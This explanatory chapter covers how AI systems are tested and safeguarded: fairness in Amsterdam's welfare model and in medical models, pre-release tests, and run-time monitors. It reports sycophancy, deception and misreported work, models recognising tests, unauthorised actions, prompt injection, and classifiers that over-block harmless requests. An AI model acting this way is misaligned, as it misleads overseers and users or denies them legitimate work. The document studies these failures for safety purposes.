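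A *changed population* is also a plausible explanation, though a lower base rate alone would have had the opposite effect. The share of a group that is wrongly flagged is (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the base rate, the proportion of applicants worth investigating, and FPR is the false positive rate. If the corrected model achieved equal shares at base rates of 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones, its false positive rate must have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. Most ordinary applicants in both groups are not worth investigating, so the same error rates would have produced more wrong flags for non-Dutch applicants, but the pilot produced fewer. If the population was responsible, something else about the applicants must have changed, such as how their assets or addresses related to problems in their applications.

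The small number of applicants could explain part of the gap. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 146 wrong flags for women and 120 for men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same relative gap would arise by chance only about one time in 200. The city also compared several characteristics, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance.

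*Noisy labels* affect both the training and the test. Staff decided whether each flag had been justified, and the pilot's bias matched the bias the city had found in its caseworkers. Staff may have been more inclined to see a problem in a non-Dutch application, which would make flags on non-Dutch applicants more likely to count as right and flags on Dutch applicants more likely to count as wrong. But human experts also judged the flags in the first trial, which showed the opposite bias, so this can't be the full explanation unless the experts' standards differed.

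The evidence does not show which of these explanations is right. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent the city their tests and received totals. They saw no sign of manipulation, but they could not check the totals against the records. The city failed to reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the corrected model differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the overall result was the same. Lighthouse Reports also does not identify the data set behind the Dutch and non-Dutch figures. The high base rates resemble those in the training data, but the ratio of wrong flags matches the one in the trial on the 2021–22 applications.

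Published accounts of the pilot are inconsistent. According to the story published by the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications as the model, but in Lighthouse Reports' methodology, the model replaced the caseworkers entirely, which left the city with nothing to compare the model against.

Still, the public knows less than this about most such systems. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions at a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of deployed public-sector AI.

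### From one hospital to another

Amsterdam at least tested its model in the same city where it used it. Hospitals often buy models developed elsewhere, and medical researchers have studied how using a model in a new place affects its fairness.

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs of 12,024 American cases. They counted a result as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three predictions. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in other American cases and 12.86 points in 1,843 cases from Colombia.

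In theory, the gap in error rates between groups stays the same if the model receives similar data at both places for patients of the same group with the same condition. In Colombia, the patients were older, some conditions were more common at a given age and sex, and the photographs differed. A correction designed for one of these changes would not have fixed the others.

A model can become unfair to different people even within the hospital that supplied its training data. The researchers trained another model to predict which patients would stay longer than three days, using data from general intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, and tested it in the same hospital's cardiac units. The largest gap between age groups was about seven points in both places. But patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups the model worked worse for in general intensive care, and among those it worked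 better for in the cardiac units. Comparing only the size of the gap would have missed this change.

The largest test so far is by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from elsewhere. They checked whether the models that were fairer in Boston were also fairer elsewhere, for 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In five combinations, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. But accuracy carried over well, so a hospital that confirms a model is accurate on its own patients may wrongly assume that the model is still fair.

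An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reports how one model performed at Stanford and then in Boston. The model identified X-rays with no sign of disease, so a false positive meant telling a sick patient that nothing was wrong. At Stanford the false positive rates for women and men differed by 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant. In Boston the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, making it 3.2 points higher for women than for men. The Stanford result was correct, but it did not show that the model would be fair in Boston.

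A model trained on X-rays often also learns to detect the patient's age, sex and race, and researchers can measure how much of this information it holds. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the models that held the least gave fairer results in new settings, on average, than choosing the models that were fairest in their original setting. Developers can make this choice before release. The approach has limits in medicine, where sex or age can be a cause of disease.

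Adding training data does not always help every group of patients. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this with intensive care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, extra data from any source improved accuracy overall and for white and black patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients recorded as "other". Choosing the added hospital with the most patients from the disadvantaged group did not reliably help that group, and neither did choosing the one whose patients were most similar.

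It mattered more whether the model predicted the outcome about as often as it occurred in the group. That is partly true by definition, since a model that predicts far too many deaths must be wrong about many patients. But the finding suggests checking base rates before collecting more records. The best results came from combining extra data with recalibration, which adjusts a finished model's risk estimates to match real outcomes.

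Giving more weight to an underrepresented group has equally mixed results. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, simulated two groups of patients. Reweighting and similar methods only added noise when the relationship between patients' features and risk was the same in both groups, but most of the methods helped the smaller group when that relationship differed. Kumar and Rose also studied deaths among heart failure patients and concluded that the effect on fairness depends on the algorithm and on how closely the place of use resembles the training data.

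These studies don't explain what went wrong in Amsterdam, because they are about hospitals and Smart Check failed in the city that built it. But they make the result there less surprising. A fairness figure applies only to the model, population and period for which it was measured, so whoever approves the system needs a new figure when any of these changes.

### Fair and still dangerous

Until 2007 Amsterdam's welfare department sent someone to the home of every applicant. This was the most intrusive policy available, but it was perfectly fair by several of the measures above, because the department investigated everyone in each group, including those who had done nothing wrong, and its initial screening missed nobody.

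An approver needs the hazard list and the actual number of people harmed to judge whether the harm is acceptable for any group. One hazard of Smart Check is that investigators pursue an applicant whose application is in order, while the applicant waits for money to live on. An approver should limit how often this may happen to anyone, as well as the difference between groups.

But unequal error is also a harm in its own right, even if the total number of errors falls. If a model halved the number of needless investigations but nearly all the remaining ones were of migrants, many applicants would be better off. Migrants would still have good reason to think the city treated them as suspects, and some would probably stop applying for benefits they were entitled to.

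How a developer closes a gap between groups matters as much as whether it closes. The first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged about 177 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 137 of every 1,000 Dutch ones. The city could have made those rates equal by wrongly flagging another 40 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants for investigation.

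## Testing the system before release

A test result, like a fairness figure, holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. Whoever approves the system therefore wants tests as close to real use as possible. Such tests are slow and expensive, and the most realistic ones expose real people to the system's mistakes. Developers normally start with cheap tests and run more realistic ones only on versions that pass.

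### Six kinds of test

For a hospital alarm, the usual tests look like this, in rising order of realism:

| Test | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the same data set | Whether the model copes with new cases like those it learned from | Little, apart from the cases lost to training |
| Data from another site | Whether it depends on one hospital's patients, machines or record-keeping | Access to the other site's records, and correct labels for them |
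| Stress and adversarial tests | How it behaves in rare or hostile situations that ordinary records hardly contain | Experts who can think of such situations |
| Trial of the whole system with its users | Whether staff understand the alarm and act on it | Staff time and a place to rehearse |
| Silent running beside the existing process | How many alarms come from live records, with their gaps, delays and true base rate | Months of waiting, while nobody acts on correct alarms |
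| Limited release | What happens once people depend on it | Real patients bear the failures |

The stress tests are the same kind developers use to expose underspecification. In adversarial tests, also called red teaming, people try to make the model misbehave.

The order is only approximate. In a trial with users, nurses can work through an invented emergency of a kind that a real ward sees once a year. A silent run has real patients but no users. Nobody was making phone calls during Duke's silent period, so it could not have revealed the unnecessary step of going through the charge nurse.

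Developers can test software agents on simulated customers before release. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes such tests for customer-service agents, in which a batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes. The tests caught a server set-up that lacked the component for reading the model's tool calls, a fault that testing the model alone would have missed. But any tool that could change something, such as a customer's account, returned an invented reply, so the tests did not cover the delays, stored records and side effects of the company's real software.

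A limited release does include those side effects. Amsterdam's pilot was a limited release, and during it the city found that its model's bias had reversed.

### The Epic sepsis model

*External validation* means testing a model on data from a place that had no part in its development. The best-known example in medicine concerns a sepsis model that Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Hospitals commonly start using such tools without testing them on their own patients, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

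The usual score for such a model is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported a confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Studies by outside researchers, the best known from 2021, generally found lower scores. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three such studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from different hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than random guessing, to 0.83.

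Wong and colleagues suggest some reasons. The model used antibiotics as an input, a case of leakage, and Epic had compared its predictions with labels that were not based on clinical criteria. Held-out records from the same hospitals would have had both faults.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. After the switch, the hospitals kept calculating the old model's scores silently, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. The new version did better everywhere, and its AUROC was in or near the range of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, or above it. These are the results for the new version:

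| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that a hospital can't safely copy another's. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught well under 60% of its cases. The AUROC is also a poor guide to how useful the alarm is on the ward. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than at Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

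Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis within that hour. At Michigan, the alarm could not have warned anyone about these patients in time, and counting them lowers the share of sepsis cases it caught from 60% to about 42%. Doctors may have recognised many of these patients without the alarm, since they were already ill when they arrived.

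The share of correct alarms also depends on what counts as correct. In the table, an alarm is correct if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. But the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse needs to know whether to act on the latest one. If only sepsis within the next four hours counted, staff would have to check between 24 and 69 high scores to find one that was correct. Hospitals can reduce this work by silencing repeat alarms for some hours.

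Encouragingly, outsiders found a fault and the maker produced a better model. But in August 2025, four years after the best-known study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original. A higher AUROC also does not prove that patients do better. Researchers would have to compare patients treated with and without the alarm to show that.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system fails in a share p of all uses, and the trials are independent of each other. The chance that n trials in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%:

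(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the system may still fail as often as once in every 1,000 uses. At a million uses a day, that is up to 1,000 failures a day. To be confident of no more than one a day, the testers would need three million trials without a failure. A single failure among 3,000 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%. If the developers then changed the model, the testers would have to start counting again, because the earlier trials were of a different model.

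The trials also have to be independent. If testers word each of 100 situations in 30 ways, they get 3,000 trials, but trials of the same situation will tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the testers learn only as much as they would from 100 trials, and the bound is 3%.

The hardest condition to meet is that the tests resemble real use. If 1% of real conversations are longer than any in the tests, and the system fails in a tenth of those, a million conversations a day would produce 1,000 failures from long conversations alone. Testing more short conversations would not reveal them.

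Stress tests can reduce the number of trials needed, provided someone has identified the hazard. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 10,000 uses, 3,000 random trials will probably not include it. But if testers run 3,000 trials of that situation and all go well, the system fails in at most 0.1% of such cases, or one in ten million uses overall. At a million uses a day, that is at most one failure every ten days. Passing 3,000 random trials would only rule out more than 1,000 failures a day. The stress-test calculation applies only to the hazard tested.

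### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it tried too hard to please the user. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

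OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing. The automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

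OpenAI has experienced staff try out each model by hand, and some of them warned that this one "felt" slightly off. The company went with the favourable numbers over their impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI used feedback from users both to train the update and to test it. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The A/B test also relied on thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for users. As with leakage, the test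 was no longer independent of the training.

A larger A/B test would not have helped much, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the model in the short run. In its first account, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

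OpenAI could have delayed the update by a few days to test the testers' misgiving, for example with a few hundred conversations in which the user is wrong or is about to do something rash. It had some reason not to cancel the update, since testers often have vague misgivings and a company that cancelled every release because of one would release nothing. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to let behaviour problems block a release, even on testers' judgement alone.

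### Why language models are harder to test

A sepsis model normally gives the same score each time it receives the same readings, but a chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer a question well once and badly the next time. If it gives a dangerous answer once in 50 tries, a tester who asks once has a 98% chance of missing it, and would have to ask about 150 times for a 95% chance of seeing it. Each reply also depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so a test made of single questions can't catch a model that agrees with the user a little more at every turn.

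The same answer can also be safe for one user and dangerous for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) examined this with 48 questions about health and money, based on posts from the discussion site Reddit. The questions covered eight themes, such as managing debt. For each theme, people with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might be poor, ill and isolated.

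The researchers put the questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without mentioning the client. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer on a scale from 1 to 7, once for a general user and once using a client's profile. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile, about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients, and 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability.

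Real users say something about themselves when they ask for advice, so the researchers asked 100 regular users per theme which facts they would mention, and ten professionals per theme which facts mattered most. The two lists were similar. Adding up to five of these facts to the question raised the safety score for highly vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the answers received when judged without the full profile.

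The exact scores deserve little weight, because Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts. o3 might mark down any answer after reading that the client is poor and isolated. The study also covers only three profiles per level of vulnerability in each theme, and it tests single questions instead of conversations. But the direction of the result was the same for all three models and both subjects, which is unsurprising. Advice to fast for a day is harmless for most adults but risky for someone on insulin, so a tester needs to know who is asking to judge whether the advice is safe.

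### Models that recognise a test

A test result is also misleading if the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Running more trials does not solve this, because the model can detect that those are tests too.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) gave GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The tests included public coding and mathematics tests and a set designed to look for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals other than the user's. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had published that set with OpenAI in September 2025. The model identified at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The tests were often recognisable by their format,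 such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The model reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend, and in 0.12% of real conversations. This reasoning also seemed to influence its decisions more often in these tests than in simulated use. The search could only find what the model wrote down, so the true figures may be higher.

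### Forecasting behaviour from real conversations

Williams and colleagues propose to test new models on conversations that look real because most of the text comes from real use. They take conversations between users and the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. A language model used as a grader then counts how many replies fall into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of replies in each category is the forecast for the new model after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same count on its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

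They tried this on releases of the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations. On GPT-5.2, the replayed conversations raised suspicions of a test about as rarely as real ones did. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in seven of the same 13.

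Predicting the rate itself was harder. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Repeating the previous model's rates would probably also produce a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. When the researchers compared the two methods for GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories, and on average it was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour had changed noticeably, and those categories matter most for a decision about release.

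The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, and estimate that without these the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also say the GPT-5.4 figures are not a pure forecast, because they improved the method after the release, though before looking at the outcomes, and corrected some errors afterwards.

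Tests before release can still miss very rare failures. The audit of about 700,000 real replies could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of roughly 29 per million replies, assuming that any kind appearing at least ten times would be noticed. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. One suggested remedy is the shortcut used in stress testing, which is to sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for that in the calculation.

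Old conversations are also a poor guide to how people will use new abilities. Agents can delete files or send messages, so replaying conversations on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool calls, a program could not distinguish the simulated continuations from real ones better than chance. This is promising, but a simulated response can look realistic and still differ from what the real tool would have returned.

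Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the researchers were right 64% of the time when predicting which of two models would behave better, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A release that tests stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relays what Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, told the Wall Street Journal. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

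Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less prone to "laziness" when a task became difficult. This persistence was an improvement, but OpenAI had to weigh it against the risk of unauthorised actions. A test that only counts finished tasks would give credit for the persistence and fail to detect those actions, so the company needed separate tests for whether the model stayed within its instructions.

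OpenAI's decision to give up a major product on the eve of its annual developer conference is the best recent evidence that testing before release can work. In 2025 it had overruled its testers because users liked the model. OpenAI also tests models before its own staff use them, and its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, describes alignment tests that can block a model from internal use.

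It is impossible to say how much harm the decision prevented, since the model never reached the public. The press reports also give no failure rates. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* mentions two safety evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor, but the Wall Street Journal had not identified them. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the model missed the standard narrowly or by a wide margin.

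Seven weeks later OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The fault may well be milder in the new model, but someone still had to decide how much of it was acceptable, and it is better to decide that before the results are in. OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests than it had found in GPT-6 Astra, so similar scores are weaker evidence that the two models will behave equally well in use.

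## Limiting what the system can do at run time

Tests before release will miss some dangerous failures. A *run-time safeguard* is a part of the system that checks, blocks, limits or hands over a case while the system is running. It is meant to keep the model's errors from causing harm without changing the model, much like the valve on Leveson's pressure tank.

Every safeguard relies on an assumption. Letting a model decline cases where its confidence is low, for example, only works if its confidence tends to be low when it is wrong. Whoever approves the system has to know what each safeguard assumes and what happens if the assumption fails.

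### Checking for unfamiliar inputs

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of monitor for a system that finds the runway in camera images while an aircraft lands. The first checks the operating conditions, such as the aircraft's position and the weather. The second, an *out-of-distribution detector*, checks whether the image resembles the training data. The third checks for signs that the model is failing, such as a runway that vanishes from one frame to the next.

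A common out-of-distribution detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case is from the average training case in units of the usual spread. If the patients in the training data have an average age of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 years, a patient aged 90 is three units away. For several features at once, the distance is

d = √((z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)),

where z is the new case, m is the average, and S records how much the features vary, separately and together. A tall, very light patient can therefore count as unusual even if the height and the weight are each ordinary. For neural networks, z usually consists of the model's internal values instead of the raw input.

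The detector relies on the assumption that the model does well on familiar inputs and badly on unfamiliar ones. Dario and colleagues call familiarity a rough proxy for performance at best, because a model can handle a strange image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. A detector that checks only the inputs also misses changes in what those inputs mean.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured how much out-of-distribution detectors help with language models. They trained safety classifiers on conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, including extreme sycophancy and lying about a failed tool call, then tested them on those failures. They set the thresholds so that ordinary safe conversations rarely caused false alarms. The classifiers alone caught 39% of the failures on average,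 and the best combination with out-of-distribution detectors caught 45%. Adding a detector helped more than making the classifier twenty times larger.

Unfamiliar conversations can also be harmless. Feng and colleagues included ordinary conversations translated into Swahili to measure how often harmless but unfamiliar text causes false alarms. Developers can add similar conversations to the training data so that they no longer look unusual, but only after users have run into the problem.

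### Handing over uncertain cases

A model *abstains* when it passes a case to a person or another system instead of answering. It usually abstains when its risk score, a measure of its uncertainty, is above a threshold. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) gives the two standard measures: *coverage*, the share of cases the model answers, and *selective risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong.

Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, an error rate of 5%. The hospital sends the 100 least certain cases to a doctor, and 30 of the 50 errors are among them. That leaves 20 errors in the other 900 cases, so coverage is 90% and selective risk is 2.2%. The doctor will also get some of the hard cases wrong. If the doctor makes 10 errors in those 100 cases, the model and the doctor together make 30 errors instead of 50.

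All of the benefit comes from the link between uncertainty and error. Here is what happens to the same 50 errors when that link weakens:

| | Errors in the 100 cases handed over | Errors in the other 900 | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain cases are often wrong | 30 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Uncertainty is unrelated to error | 5 | 45 | 5.0% |
| The model is confident in all its errors | 0 | 50 | 5.6% |

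In the last two rows, the doctor does the same amount of work for almost no benefit. Distribution shift can cause this, and it usually increases the number of errors too. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested abstention on artificially distorted data and on cancer images from a different hospital system. As the shift grew, the models became worse at identifying the cases they would get wrong, and they made more of their errors with high confidence.

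According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), many studies of abstention either assume that a useful confidence score already exists or concentrate on optimising one. The engineers Heyn and colleagues interviewed could not assume that such a score existed, and some did not know which score would show that a classification was right.

To detect the problem, a hospital has to send the doctor a random sample of the cases the model is confident about, as well as the cases it hands over. The errors are in the cases the model is confident about, which nobody would otherwise check.

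### A guarantee and its condition

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's scores into a guarantee. Instead of a single answer, the system gives a set of possible answers, such as two diagnoses, and promises that the set will contain the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. The usual procedure needs calibration cases, which are cases with known outcomes that developers did not use for training:

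1. For each calibration case, the developer calculates how badly the true answer fits the model's prediction, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
2. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the developer takes the 90th smallest of these scores as the limit.
3. For a new case, the system includes every answer whose score is no higher than the limit.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its true answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being within the limit. In general, with X for the input, Y for the true answer, C(X) for the set and α for the permitted error rate,

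P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee works for any model, though a bad model gives larger sets. But it assumes that run-time cases are *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that shuffling them together would not change any probabilities. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that violations of it are very common.

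*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease on a second population of patients. The models gave sets of possible answers, which should have contained the right answer 90% of the time. The actual rate, called coverage, was only 22% to 25%. Two of the models gave a single answer for nearly every patient, so a hospital that called a doctor only when there was more than one answer would rarely have called one. About three quarters of those single answers were wrong. According to the study, an operator who sees coverage fall that far can tell immediately that the model is outside its valid range. But calculating coverage requires the patients' true diagnoses.

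A shift does not always do this much damage. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight prediction tasks in a supply chain through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% in some tasks and by more than 70% in others. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results had almost no correlation with the size of the drop. An out-of-distribution alarm is therefore a reason to check the model's answers, but it is a poor measure of how wrong they are.

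Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average across all cases. In an example in *CLEAR* (2025), the overall target was 90% coverage, but coverage for extreme inputs was 70% or less. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee does not hold for each diagnosis separately, so a change in how common the diagnoses are can break it. A hospital that knows its own base rates can reweight the calibration cases to match them.

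The sets can also become too large to be useful. A set that contains every diagnosis is never wrong, but no doctor can act on it. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) suggests *conformal risk control* as a way to abstain in such cases. This method limits the expected value of a chosen loss instead of the share of wrong sets. Developers could choose a loss that counts both errors and abstentions, but the method also assumes exchangeability.

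### Screening what goes in and what comes out

A language model can give a dangerous answer with full confidence, so developers add separate classifiers that screen requests and replies and block the forbidden ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports results for its own classifiers in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Its first version reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but the system refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and needed 23.7% more computing power. In the newer version, a check of the model's internal activations, which takes very little computing power, covers all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This version refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real use and adds about 1% to the computing power needed.

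These are good figures, but dangerous requests are so rare that most of the requests even an excellent classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10 million requests a day are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly refusing 0.05% of the rest. It blocks 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

A developer can also be much more cautious. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the system blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. In *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when testers counted blocked answers as failures. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a later retuning reduced these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic tightened another classifier after outside researchers reported a weakness,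 and acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new version flags harmless coding requests more often.

Screening is less reliable in biology because the exchange itself often doesn't show whether a request is dangerous. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and their questions could look much like a poisoner's. Better training data for the classifier won't fully solve this, because the requests differ in what the person intends to do with the answer.

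### Instructions that arrive at run time

An agent that reads web pages, emails or files takes in text written by strangers. In *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in that text, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. This is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between instructions and other content. The hidden instructions may be written long after training, so auditing the training data cannot remove them.

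One defence is to search incoming text for instructions. The layered defence in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) kept 94.3% of the agent's normal task performance but wrongly flagged 5.7% of legitimate documents. Most of these contained language that looks like instructions, as technical manuals do. Other detectors reduce performance far more. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites an earlier test in which false alarms from a detector reduced the share of harmless tasks GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

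*Permission limits* don't depend on recognising an attack. If an agent that summarises invoices has no tool for making payments, it can't make one, whatever instructions an invoice contains. These limits rely on someone knowing beforehand what the task requires, and on being enforced outside the model. An agent can also exceed its task without being attacked. Anthropic describes one that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing records but tried to assign a role with full control of the account.

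*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a program that checks each of an agent's actions against a permission policy. Without Progent, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a workplace chat application, 19% in banking and never in an office workspace. Progent reduced the average success rate across the three to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but according to the paper, that attack may have been weak.

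With this defence in place, the agent completed 20.8% of its tasks in the chat application instead of 47.5%, and 28.5% instead of 56.3% in the workspace, where there had been no successful attacks to prevent. It also needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar trade-off across many defences. Those that only reformat the text need little computing and left the agent about as useful as before, but they hardly improved security. Those that supervise the agent's actions needed up to three times as much computing.

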